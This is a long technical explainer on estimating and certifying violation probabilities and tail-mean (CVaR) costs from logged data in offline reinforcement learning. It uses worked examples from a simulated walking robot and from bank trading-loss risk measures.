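# Estimating the probability of a violation and the average severity of the worst runs from logged data in offline reinforcement learning

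## Two safety targets and what a log can say about them

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from records of past decisions, without trying anything out while it learns. The records can come from the ordinary running of the system. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of taking each available action in each situation, or state. The method suits settings where experiments can do harm and nobody has a good simulator. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, include clinical trials and online education among these settings because the "environment" consists of patients and students.

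A log consists of runs. A run, also called a trajectory or an episode, is one complete sequence of states, actions and costs. A cost can be anything a designer wants less of, such as seconds spent too close to a pedestrian. The run's total cost, C, is the sum of these costs.

Every safety question about a log involves two policies. The logging policy, called the "behaviour policy" in the literature, made the recorded decisions, and the target policy is the one we want to evaluate before deploying it. Where they differ, each run needs an importance weight w, which is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. For example, if the only choice in a run is between braking and swerving, and the logging policy brakes 50% of the time while the target policy brakes 90% of the time, then a logged run with braking has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and one with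 swerving has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The definitions are easiest to understand when the two policies are the same and every weight is 1.

Safety usually enters as a limit on the average of C. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the common form, which maximises reward subject to caps on expected cost and on how far the new policy may stray from the logging policy. A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed it in some runs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) imagine a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, yet one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They also measured this effect on a simulated navigation task with the same budget. Policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization,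 a standard method, had a mean cost of 19, but their worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) describe two kinds of requirement that go beyond average cost. A chance constraint limits how often the cost C crosses a fixed threshold. They recommend this kind of measure where failure is a definite event, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst runs. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), most reinforcement-learning work on tail risk defaults to CVaR.

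### Twenty runs

Suppose a simulated robot logs 20 runs of 1,000 steps each, and every step inside a hazard zone costs 1. Total cost then counts the steps in the zone and cannot exceed 1,000. In order, the costs are

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 14, 30, 90.

For now, we assume this list is the policy's full distribution of outcomes, so each entry has probability 1/20. The mean is 8.95. We set the threshold c to 25.

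The violation probability p is the chance that a run's cost exceeds c. Two runs exceed c, so p = 0.10. The severity given violation is the average cost of those two runs, (30 + 90)/2 = 60.

The other two quantities start from a share of runs, called the tail fraction τ, instead of a cost. Here τ is 0.20, which picks out the worst four runs. Value at risk (VaR) is the cost that the worst τ share of runs exceeds, which is 8 here. The tail mean, also called CVaR or expected shortfall, is the average cost of those runs, (10 + 14 + 30 + 90)/4 = 36.

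When τ does not pick out a whole number of runs, the tail mean includes only part of one run. With τ = 0.125, the worst share is two and a half runs, so the tail mean counts all of the 90 and the 30 but only half of the 14, which gives (90 + 30 + 7)/2.5 = 50.8. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) work through cases of this kind in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*.

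Small changes to the list separate the four numbers:

| Run costs | p (c = 25) | Severity given violation | VaR (τ = 0.20) | Tail mean (τ = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 0.10 | 60 | 8 | 36 |
| Worst run costs 900, not 90 | 0.10 | 465 | 8 | 238.5 |
| Second-worst run costs 20, not 30 | 0.05 | 90 | 8 | 33.5 |

Making the worst run ten times worse doesn't change p or VaR. Sarykalin and colleagues consider this insensitivity a drawback when rare, huge losses matter and an advantage when the data on them are poor. The last row shows why severity given violation is a bad target by itself. The policy has improved, since one violation has gone and nothing else has changed, but severity rises from 60 to 90 because the milder violation no longer lowers the average. The tail mean falls, as it should. The useful comparison is therefore between p and the tail mean, with severity as a description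 of the violations.

### A warning about α

Papers rarely write τ for the tail fraction, and often use it for a trajectory instead. Many write α, which can mean either the tail fraction or one minus it. Tetteh and Fleming use α = 0.1 for the worst 10% of runs. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) gives 0.95 and 0.99 as typical values of α, which mean the worst 5% and the worst 1%. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), which introduced the standard way of optimising CVaR, uses β for the level and α for a cost. Chow and colleagues describe CVaR in words as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, but their formula divides by 1 − α and so averages the worst 1 − α.

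Confusing the level with the tail fraction can make an unsafe policy look safe. On the 20 runs, a tail fraction of 0.20 corresponds to a level of 0.80. Someone who mistakes the 0.80 for a tail fraction averages the worst 16 runs instead of the worst four, gets 11.2 instead of 36, and passes a policy that breaks a limit of 25.

### One curve, two readings and an area

Consider the probability that a run's cost C exceeds t, plotted as a curve against t. The curve starts high, steps down at each logged cost, and reaches zero at the largest. It is one minus the cumulative distribution function of C. Its height at the cost c is p, and the cost at which it first falls to τ or below is VaR. Requiring p to be at most τ is therefore equivalent to requiring VaR to be at most c. Sarykalin and colleagues state this equivalence for chance constraints in general.

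The tail mean depends on more of the curve. A run that costs 90 overshoots a VaR of 8 by 82, and averaging such overshoots over all runs (counting zero for runs below VaR) gives the area under the curve to the right of VaR. Dividing by τ turns this into an average over the worst runs alone:

tail mean = VaR + (1/τ) × ∫ P(C > t) dt, with t running from VaR upward.

On the list, the curve has height 0.20 between costs 8 and 10, 0.15 between 10 and 14, 0.10 between 14 and 30, and 0.05 between 30 and 90. The areas are 0.4, 0.6, 1.6 and 3.0, which add up to 5.6. Dividing by 0.20 gives 28, and 8 + 28 = 36, as before. More than half the area lies between 30 and 90, where a single run keeps the curve above zero. Most of the statistical difficulty comes from this dependence on so few runs. We can estimate the height of the curve at one point fairly well from a log, but the area depends on how far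 the curve extends to the right, where there are the fewest runs.

### From one target to the other

Limiting the tail mean also limits the violation probability. VaR is never larger than the tail mean, because the tail mean averages costs at or above VaR. If the tail mean is at most c, then VaR is also at most c, and by the equivalence above p is at most τ. Rockafellar and Uryasev noted that investment portfolios with low CVaR must also have low VaR. On the list, the tail mean is 36, so a threshold of 40 instead of 25 would satisfy the tail-mean limit and guarantee p ≤ 0.20. The actual p at that threshold is 0.05, so the guarantee can be quite loose. The guarantee also requires defining a violation as a cost of more than c. A policy that costs exactly c in every run has a tail mean of c, but every run would be a violation if reaching c counted as one.

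Runs can meet the violation-probability limit and still break the tail-mean limit. With c back at 25, p is 0.10, below τ = 0.20, but the tail mean is 36. Raising the worst run to 900 leaves p unchanged and lifts the tail mean to 238.5. The tail-mean limit is therefore the stricter of the two at the same c and τ. This stricter limit is useful in optimisation. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) restates the standard result that, where cost is a convex function of the decision, the CVaR constraint is the tightest convex constraint that still guarantees the chance constraint. Convexity makes the optimisation tractable because it rules out false local optima, but it does not make the tail-mean limit easier to check from a log.

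A known maximum cost D repairs the converse in part. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) writes the tail mean of a cost between 0 and D as the integral, from 0 to D, of P(C > t)/τ capped at 1. Below c the capped ratio contributes at most c in all. Above c it never exceeds min(1, p/τ), so

tail mean ≤ c + (D − c) × min(1, p/τ).

For the robot, with D = 1,000, p = 0.10 and τ = 0.20, the right-hand side is 25 + 975 × 0.5 = 512.5, while the true tail mean is 36. Knowing p and D does bound the tail mean, but the bound gets looser as D grows.

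In one case p and D give the tail mean exactly, with no need for a bound. Suppose a run costs either 0 or D and nothing in between: the robot falls or it does not. The curve then has height p all the way from 0 to D, and the integral collapses to

tail mean = D × min(1, p/τ).

Tetteh and Fleming's imaginary policy fits this pattern, with D = 100 and p = 0.10. Its tail mean is 100 at τ = 0.10 and 50 at τ = 0.20. Here the tail mean adds no information beyond p, and anyone who can bound p can bound the tail mean by multiplication. Estimating the two targets can require different data only if costs vary among the bad runs or D is unknown.

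### Estimating and certifying

So far we have treated the 20 runs as the full distribution of outcomes. In practice they are a sample, and how much data is enough depends on whether someone wants a good estimate or a certificate.

An estimate is good if its typical error is small. A certificate is an upper confidence bound, computed from the log by a procedure whose result is at or above the true value with a stated probability, say 95%, under stated assumptions. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) makes this distinction for rewards, where a high predicted value is not enough and the user wants a lower bound that is correct at a confidence level chosen in advance. For costs, the user needs an upper bound instead.

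Suppose a policy's true violation probability is 0.001. A log of 20 runs will almost certainly contain no violations, and the obvious estimate of zero is off by only 0.001. But a policy with a violation probability of 0.10 also has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of producing 20 runs without a violation. A method that reported an upper bound below 0.10 for every such log would be wrong about that policy 12% of the time, and a 95% certificate may be wrong at most 5% of the time. A valid 95% certificate from this log therefore can't be below 0.10, which is 100 times the true probability.

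The tail mean has the same problem. Suppose again that the 20-run list is the true distribution, and that we draw a new log of 20 runs from it. The new log misses the cost of 90 with probability 0.36, and its tail mean is then usually 25 or less. A policy whose true tail mean is 36 would therefore pass on about one log in three. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) notes more generally that a CVaR computed from samples may not be a safe approximation of the chance constraint. Using the tail mean to bound the probability of a violation requires the true tail mean or a certified bound on it.

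With enough runs, the violation probability can be estimated accurately whatever the costs look like, because each run contributes only a yes or a no. More runs may not be enough for the tail mean. Suppose the robot also has a hidden accident that happens once in 1,000 runs. A log of 20 runs misses it 98% of the time. The accident changes p by less than 0.001, but if it has a cost of 1,000,000, it raises the tail mean at τ = 0.20 to at least 0.001 × 1,000,000/0.20 = 5,000. A log that misses the accident gives no hint of this. The same argument applies to a longer log, with a rarer accident and a higher cost. Bahadur and Savage used this reasoning to prove a theorem for ordinary means in 1956. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) states the consequence that no useful confidence interval for a mean exists without some bound, known in advance, on the size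 of large values.

Comparing the tail mean with VaR at the same τ is unfair to the tail mean, as Sarykalin and colleagues object, because the two then measure different parts of the distribution. Only one run in 20 has a cost above the robot's tail mean of 36 at τ = 0.20, so the tail mean needs more data partly because it concerns rarer runs. However, matching the levels does not remove the hidden accident.

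Removing it requires an assumption from outside the log. If the robot's cost cannot exceed 1,000, the accident can add at most 0.001 × 1,000/0.20 = 5 to the tail mean. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) rely on such limits in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*. They put a confidence band around the whole cumulative distribution and search the band for the curve that makes the chosen quantity worst. For a tail mean of costs, that curve puts all the probability the band leaves undetermined at the maximum cost. Where costs have no natural upper limit, *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the usual substitutes, a known variance parameter or a condition on the tail. Prashanth and colleagues use the tail condition for CVaR itself. They assume either that large costs become exponentially rare or that the cost raised to some power greater than one has an average below a known number.

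## A walking robot that fails once in 2,800 runs: certifying a policy from its own logs

A policy is easiest to certify from its own logs, because every importance weight is then 1. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with a measured failure rate. The paper uses a physics simulator in which Go2, a four-legged robot, walks over bumps and hollows of up to 10 cm. A run fails if the robot falls, hits something with its body or thigh at more than 80 newtons, gets stuck, or does not reach the end of the terrain in time. The starting policy failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 runs, or about once in 2,800.

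They estimated this figure from 119,990 simulated runs, using a learned risk score to steer the runs towards difficult terrain and then reweighting the outcomes to correct for the steering. At least 681 of those runs failed, whereas about 43 would have failed on ordinary terrain. A log of normal operation doesn't contain these extra failures. From here on, we take 3.58 in 10,000 as the true violation probability p, count any failure as a violation, and assume that the log holds n independent, ordinary runs.

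### Estimating the failure rate

The obvious estimate of p is the share of logged runs that failed. A single run contributes a 0 or a 1 with variance p(1 − p), so the share over n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error. For small p it is very nearly

relative error ≈ 1/√(np) = 1/√(expected number of failures).

The precision therefore depends on the number of failures in the log, and a longer log helps only because it tends to contain more of them. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%. This robot needs about 280,000 runs to produce that many, and He and colleagues cite that number of runs as their reason for not sampling terrain uniformly. A log of 10,000 runs contains 3.58 failures on average, which gives a relative error of 53%. Reducing the error to 1% would take 28 million runs.

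### Certifying the failure rate

Certifying that the failure rate is below a fixed limit can take much less data. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 runs. The robot's true rate is 1 in 2,800, so the log only has to be large enough to rule out rates at least 2.8 times the true one.

A policy with failure rate p gets through n runs without failing with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a log of n runs with no failures rules out every rate above 3/n with 95% confidence. This result is known as the rule of three. Certifying a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 this way takes 3,000 runs without a failure. The robot's failure rate is lower than that, but it gets through 3,000 runs without failing only 34% of the time. He and colleagues ran 50 trials on a real robot arm. By the same rule, 50 trials without a failure would certify only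 that the failure rate is below about 6%.

Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. If the log contains k failures, their upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. To see why the bound is valid, fix the true rate p. The bound falls below p only when the log has so few failures that a count that low or lower has a probability under 5%. By construction that happens in fewer than 5% of logs. For 10,000 runs, the bounds are as follows:

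| Failures in 10,000 runs | 95% upper bound, per 10,000 runs | Chance of this count for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 10% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 18% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 21% |
| 4 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 14% |

The limit of 1 in 1,000 is 10 in this table's units, so the robot passes with four failures or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.71. With 20,000 runs, it can fail up to 12 times and the probability of passing rises to 0.97. The certificate in the table's top row is wrong, because a log without failures gives a bound of 3.0, below the true rate of 3.58. Such a log occurs only 2.8% of the time, within the 5% that the method allows.

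When a policy fails less often, its failure rate takes more runs to estimate, but the policy is more likely to pass a certification test. He and colleagues reduced the failure rate to 1.47 in 10,000 through further training and a gate that switches between two policies. Observing 100 failures would now take 680,000 runs instead of 280,000, but the chance of passing the 10,000-run test rises from 0.71 to 0.98.

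All of this requires independent runs. If a log repeats the same stretch of ground many times, its failures cluster, and n makes the evidence look stronger than it is. He et al. faced this problem on LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, where each policy tried 2,000 starting scenes three times. They computed the uncertainty by resampling whole scenes, because the three attempts at a scene are not independent.

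### Putting a price on each failure

He and colleagues recorded whether the robot failed but did not assign a cost to failures, so we need hypothetical costs to measure severity. Suppose a successful run costs nothing, a failure does €100 of damage on average, and no failure can cost more than D = €10,000, the price of writing off the robot. All euro amounts below are also hypothetical.

We set the tail fraction τ to 0.001, so the tail mean is the average cost of the worst run in every 1,000. Failures are rarer than that, which means that the worst share contains all of them, topped up with successful runs that cost nothing. The tail mean is then simply the average cost of all runs divided by τ:

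tail mean = p × (severity given violation)/τ = 0.358 × €100 ≈ €36.

The certificate for p also gives one for the tail mean, because no failure costs more than D and the tail mean is therefore at most D × p/τ. With four failures in 10,000 runs, the upper bound on p is 9.15 in 10,000, so the tail mean is at most 0.92 D, or about €9,200. This 95% certificate is valid but nearly useless. It is only 8% below the assumed maximum of €10,000, which could have been certified without any log, and it is still some 250 times the true value.

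The bound is so poor partly because it uses only the number of failures, not their costs. Suppose all four cost less than €500, and we had chosen €500 as a threshold before looking at the log. We can then bound two rates, each with 97.5% confidence so that both bounds hold together with 95% confidence. The rate is at most 10.2 in 10,000 for failures of any size and at most 3.7 in 10,000 for failures above €500, of which the log has none. Assigning a cost of €500 to every failure, plus €9,500 to each one above the threshold, gives a tail mean of at most €4,000.

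That is less than half the earlier figure, but about €3,500 of it comes from failures costing more than €500, and the log contains none of those. Using the observed costs more carefully can reduce only the remaining €500.

### Bounds that use the whole log

Statisticians have published general bounds on the tail mean of costs that lie between 0 and a known D. These bounds need no dividing line and apply at any τ. They differ mainly in how fast they loosen as τ gets smaller.

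Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller proposed one of the best known in 2019. Like the method of Chandak and colleagues, it puts a confidence band around the cost distribution and takes the tail mean of the worst curve inside. With 95% confidence, the true curve of P(C > t) lies nowhere more than ε above the logged one, where

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/2n), with δ = 0.05.

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrite the resulting bound in a form that makes the construction easy to see:

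tail mean ≤ (ε/τ) × D + (1 − ε/τ) × (the log's tail mean at tail fraction τ − ε).

To compute the bound, we move probability ε from the lower-cost runs to the maximum cost D. The worst share τ then consists of a slice of size ε in which every run has cost D, and the worst logged runs fill the remaining τ − ε. If ε is at least τ, the moved probability fills the whole worst share and the bound is D.

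For 10,000 runs ε is 0.0122, so the construction treats 122 runs as if each had written off the robot. At τ = 0.10 the worst share holds 1,000 runs, and the bound is about €1,220. At τ = 0.001 the worst share holds only ten runs, so all of them are treated as write-offs and the bound equals D. It stays at D until ε drops below 0.001, which takes about 1.5 million runs.

The weakness comes from giving the band the same width everywhere. A logged curve is most uncertain near a height of one half, where its standard deviation is 0.5/√n. At a height of τ = 0.001, the standard deviation is only about √(τ/n), or 0.0003 for 10,000 runs. The band is about 39 times wider than that because it must also cover the middle of the curve. Averaging over the worst share of runs means dividing by τ, which makes the band's error proportional to 1/(τ√n). The tail's own uncertainty would give an error proportional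 to 1/√(nτ). When τ becomes ten times smaller, the band therefore needs 100 times as many runs for the same error, while a bound that scales as 1/√(nτ) needs only ten times as many.

The band's upper bound depends on the maximum cost, D, as the formula above shows, but not on the minimum cost. The 2019 paper stated that the bound did not depend on the maximum cost. Thomas (2020) withdrew that claim in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* after a reader, Joe Vincent, noticed the mistake.

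The better dependence on τ is older than the band. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, treated the two directions of error separately. A certificate has to guard against logs that look too good, and in that direction his bound is

tail mean ≤ log's tail mean + D × √(5 ln(3/δ)/(nτ)).

For logs that look too bad he had only a 1/τ dependence. Ying Wang and Fuqing Gao repaired that in 2010. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019), in *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, give a refined version of their inequality. For costs between −b and b, the chance that the log's tail mean is off by x or more is at most

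6 × exp(−nτ(x/b)²/(10 + 1.6x/b)).

Subtracting D/2 from every cost makes b equal to D/2 here.

Neither result strictly covers the robot. Brown assumed continuously distributed costs, but 99.96% of the robot's runs cost exactly zero. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) observes that the later proofs appear to need continuity too, although their authors did not mention it. Adding a random fraction of a cent to every cost would satisfy the assumption. The 2023 paper proves a bound that holds for any costs in the range, with a margin of D × [√(3 ln(2/δ)/(nτ)) + 15 ln(2/δ)/(nτ)].

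So far every margin has been a multiple of D, however mild the failures in the log. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, removed part of this dependence. They constructed a new variable whose ordinary mean equals the tail mean, and applied Bernstein's inequality to it, which gives tighter bounds when the variance is small. Write T for the true tail mean and L for ln(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − 2δ, T exceeds the log's tail mean by at most

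max{√(12TDL/(5nτ)), 3DL/(nτ)} + T × [√(L/(2nτ)) + L/(3nτ)].

Under the main square root, T × D has replaced D², and it is far smaller if failures are rare or mild. T appears on both sides of the inequality, so the certificate is the largest T that satisfies it. For 95% confidence, δ has to be 0.025.

The table compares these bounds for the robot at τ = 0.001, assuming that the log's tail mean is close to the true value of €36. The last row is the simple bound from the failure count.

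| Bound | Runs before it falls below D | Runs before it is within 0.1 D of the log's tail mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Learned-Miller's band | 1.5 million | 150 million |
| Brown | 21,000 | 2.0 million |
| Wang and Gao, refined by Kagrecha and colleagues | 16,000 | 1.2 million |
| *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* | 87,000 | 2.1 million |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | 21,000 | 130,000 |
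| Clopper–Pearson bound on p, times D/τ | 10,000, in 71% of logs | Never |

The count-based bound stays loose because it assigns every failure the full cost D, so it can't fall below 0.36 D even with unlimited data. But at 10,000 runs it is the only bound in the table below D, and the version with a dividing line at €500 is tighter still. The general inequalities have to hold for every cost distribution in the range, so their proofs use loose constants, while the count-based bounds use exact binomial probabilities. For a short log of rare failures, a practitioner should start with the count-based bound and switch to Mhammedi and colleagues' bound once the log reaches some tens of thousands of runs.

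The band does poorly only when τ is small. Its margin is smaller than Brown's whenever τ is above about 0.07, whatever the length of the log, so it is the better choice of the two for someone who cares about the worst 20% of runs. Mhammedi and colleagues themselves say that it gives very sharp results in practice.

### A floor under every bound

Better inequalities could not fully close the gap between €36 and these certificates, and a short argument shows how much of it would remain.

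To quantify the earlier example of a hidden accident, imagine a second robot that is identical to the first except that each run has a 1/n chance of a freak accident of severity D. The probability that a log of n runs from this second robot contains no accident, and so looks just like a log from the first, is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.37.

Suppose a procedure produces valid 95% upper bounds on the tail mean for every cost distribution between 0 and D, and let s be the share of the first robot's logs for which its bound is below the second robot's tail mean. The procedure is then wrong for the second robot at least 0.37 × s of the time. A valid procedure can be wrong at most 0.05 of the time, so s is at most 0.136. In at least 86% of the first robot's logs, the bound must therefore be at least as high as the second robot's tail mean, which reflects an accident that the first robot never has.

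The accident takes up 1/n of the worst share τ and fills it with the cost D. If T is the first robot's tail mean, the second robot's is at least

T + (D − T)/(nτ),

which is about T + D/(nτ) when T is small compared with D. With 10,000 runs and τ = 0.001, the extra amount is a tenth of D. No valid method can certify less than about €1,036 in more than 14% of logs, although the true tail mean is €36. If the log has 1,000 runs or fewer, the accident fills the entire worst share and the floor is D itself. Making the accident twice as likely gives a floor about €1,000 higher, which then applies in at least 63% of logs.

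The same accident barely affects the violation probability p. It raises p by at most 1/n, from 3.58 to 4.58 in 10,000, which is still below the certificate of 9.15 in 10,000 from a log with four failures.

The floor also means that certifying the tail mean takes a longer log than estimating the failure rate. A hundred failures in 280,000 runs are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 10%. At that length D/(nτ) is still €36, as much as the true tail mean, so a valid certificate usually has to be at least twice the true value. The two figures match because one write-off costs as much as a hundred ordinary failures and the log holds a hundred failures. Reducing the amount the floor adds to a tenth of the tail mean takes 1,000 failures, or 2.8 million runs. In general, the number of failures needed grows with the ratio of the maximum cost to the average cost of a failure. If every failure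 cost exactly D, the ratio would be 1, and certifying the tail mean would be no harder than certifying p.

A larger τ doesn't help either. At τ = 0.10, the floor's extra amount falls from €1,000 to €10, but the tail mean falls by the same factor, from €36 to €0.36.

If D has no known limit, the floor has none either. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, prove a version of this for picking the option with the smallest tail mean. With no restriction on the cost distributions, any method that guarantees a given error rate needs an infinite number of samples on average. They therefore assume a known limit on the average of some power of the cost, as Prashanth and colleagues do, though they solve the same task for value at risk without any assumption on the distributions.

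### What better inequalities could still gain

Work from 2025 and 2026 has changed these limits little. Pariente and Indelman's main theorem bounds the tail mean of one variable using the curve of another, which is useful when the second takes less computation to simulate. Applied to a log, the theorem reproduces the 2019 band and reduces to D at the same point. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), on planning when a robot sees only part of its surroundings, also restates the band bound.

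*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) finds that, for costs between 0 and D, the smallest error any estimator can guarantee in the worst case is proportional to D/√(nτ), plus a term for the privacy protection that is the paper's main subject. Brown's bound already shrinks at the D/√(nτ) rate, so new work can improve on it only in the constants or for favourable distributions.

The robot's distribution is favourable because its failures are rare and mild, and in this case the remaining gap is easy to measure in units of D/(nτ). The floor is 1 unit above the true tail mean. A log without failures gives a certificate of 3 units by the rule of three, and the corresponding term in Mhammedi and colleagues' bound is about 11. A perfect inequality would therefore improve on existing methods by a factor of a few, perhaps ten.

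The other way to lower the certificate is to lower D. A cut-out that limited the damage from any fall to €1,000 would reduce the floor's extra amount as much as a log ten times as long. The limit has to come from the engineering, not from the largest cost in the log, because the robot with the freak accident would usually have produced a log whose largest cost was just as low.

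## Bank trading losses: when large costs are heavy-tailed

Nearly every certificate for the walking robot's tail mean relied on a maximum cost D that came from the robot's engineering. A bank's trading desk has no comparable limit on its losses. For example, a desk that has sold borrowed shares must eventually buy them back, however high the price has risen. Banks have measured the tail of their trading losses for three decades, first with VaR and now with the tail mean, and economists have argued over how much data each measure needs.

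Here a run is one trading day, the policy is the portfolio, and C is the day's loss. The bank estimates risk from the portfolio's own past losses, so every importance weight is still 1. Banks label risk measures by the level 1 − τ instead of the tail fraction τ, so "99% VaR" has τ = 0.01, and "97.5% expected shortfall" is the tail mean with τ = 0.025.

### Why regulators changed the measure

J.P. Morgan popularised VaR in 1993. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for the capital that banks hold against losses, wrote it into its rules. The market stress of 2007–08 exposed weaknesses in those rules, and the Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) replaced 99% VaR with expected shortfall. The Committee said the change was needed to capture "tail risk", meaning losses beyond the VaR level. The 2019 revision, published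 under the same title, kept the change. The current rule text from the Bank for International Settlements requires banks that use their own risk models to compute expected shortfall every day at the 97.5% level.

Suppose a bank lends €100 to a borrower who has a 0.7% chance of repaying nothing. The 99% VaR is zero because the chance of a loss is below 1%, and it would still be zero if the loan were €100 million. *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2005) presents two cases in which ignoring such losses causes serious trouble: a concentrated loan portfolio and foreign exchange during market stress.

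VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose the bank splits the €100 equally between two such borrowers, who default independently. The bank is now far less likely to lose everything, but the chance of at least one default is 1.4%, so the 99% VaR rises from zero to €50. A bank that minimised VaR would therefore keep the single borrower. The tail mean at τ = 0.01 falls from €70 to about €50. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori proved in 2001 that the tail mean never penalises diversification, even when losses come in jumps as they do here. Yamai and Yoshiba cite this result in an earlier paper.

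### How much accuracy the change costs

Yamai and Yoshiba, who documented VaR's faults, also compared it with expected shortfall in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (2002). They judged expected shortfall better on tail risk, diversification and consistency with expected-utility theory, but worse on the stability of its estimates. Their 2005 paper confirmed that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy.

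How much larger depends on how quickly large losses become rare. A loss is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as x^(−a), where a is the tail index. Doubling the loss divides its probability by 2^a, which is 8 for a = 3 and 4 for a = 2. Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, measured the effect by simulation. They drew losses from Student-t distributions, whose tail index equals their degrees of freedom, and estimated both measures by sorting the losses, reading off VaR, and averaging the losses beyond it. They repeated this for ten million simulated logs of each length and compared the estimates with the true values. The table gives the standard errors as percentages of the true value.

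| Length of log | VaR, a = 2.5 | Shortfall, a = 2.5 | VaR, a = 3 | Shortfall, a = 3 | VaR, a = 4 | Shortfall, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 33 | 38 | 27 | 27 | 21 | 19 |
| 2 years | 22 | 29 | 19 | 21 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 years | 9 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 years | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Both measures have large errors. With 300 days and a = 2.5, the middle 99% of estimates ranged from 0.61 to 2.46 times the true value for VaR and from 0.54 to 2.64 times for expected shortfall. Danielsson and Zhou concluded that VaR is the more accurate measure and that logs of 500 days or fewer contain very little signal about either. Their table supports the conclusion about short logs better than the one about VaR. VaR is clearly more accurate at a = 2.5, but its advantage is small at a = 3, and at a = 4 expected shortfall is at least as accurate.

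They also tested both measures on 7,686 American stocks, using daily returns from 1926 to 2014. Nobody knows the true risk of a real stock, so they estimated the errors by resampling each stock's history in blocks of 200 days. The relative error of expected shortfall averaged 0.91 times that of VaR in samples of 600 days, 0.96 times in samples of 1,000 days and 1.01 times in samples of 5,000 days. This suggests that expected shortfall can be estimated slightly more accurately than VaR from short logs.

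That result may be unreliable, because resampling can never produce a loss larger than the largest one in the sample and so leaves out much of what makes a tail mean uncertain. In a revised version of the paper, Danielsson and Zhou (2017) report figures that fit this explanation. With both measures at the 99% level and 300 days of data, resampled stocks gave a standard error of 16% for expected shortfall and 21% for VaR. In simulations, where the true value is known, expected shortfall had the larger standard error, at 56% against 33% for VaR when the tail index a was 2.5, and 22% against 18% when a was 5. The stocks had an average tail index of 3.31, between those two values.

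Other simulations broadly agree. *Uncertainty Comparison Between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2023) simulated normal and t-distributed losses, both independent and correlated from day to day, and found 99% VaR better than 97.5% expected shortfall when tails are heavier. *Benchmarking of Unconditional VaR and ES Calculation Methods* (Isogai, Bank of Japan, 2014) found that expected shortfall tends to be more biased and less stable than VaR at high confidence levels.

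These results concern precision, and regulators had other reasons for the change. Danielsson and Zhou concede that expected shortfall is harder to manipulate, because VaR depends on a single point of the loss distribution and a trader can choose positions whose losses fall beyond it. But they suggest that anyone who needs expected shortfall might as well estimate VaR and multiply it by a constant. For power-law losses, with both measures at the same level, the constant is a/(a − 1), or 1.5 when a = 3. This works only if losses beyond VaR follow the same power law as those near it. For the €100 loan, VaR is zero, so multiplying it by a constant cannot give the expected shortfall of €70.

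### The same comparison for a violation probability

Safety requirements usually limit the violation probability p instead of VaR. Whether the finance result applies to p depends on how precisely we can estimate each quantity from a log of n runs. We can calculate this precision directly for the Pareto distribution, where P(C > x) = x^(−a) for every x above 1.

If the threshold c is the true VaR, then p equals τ. As with the robot's failures, the variance of the estimated p divided by p² is then close to 1/(nτ), where nτ is the expected number of runs beyond the threshold. We can use 1/(nτ) as the unit for the other two quantities.

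VaR is the cost x at which P(C > x) = τ, so VaR = τ^(−1/a). A small percentage error in the estimate of this probability causes a percentage error in VaR that is smaller by a factor of a. The relative variance of the VaR estimate is therefore 1/a² units.

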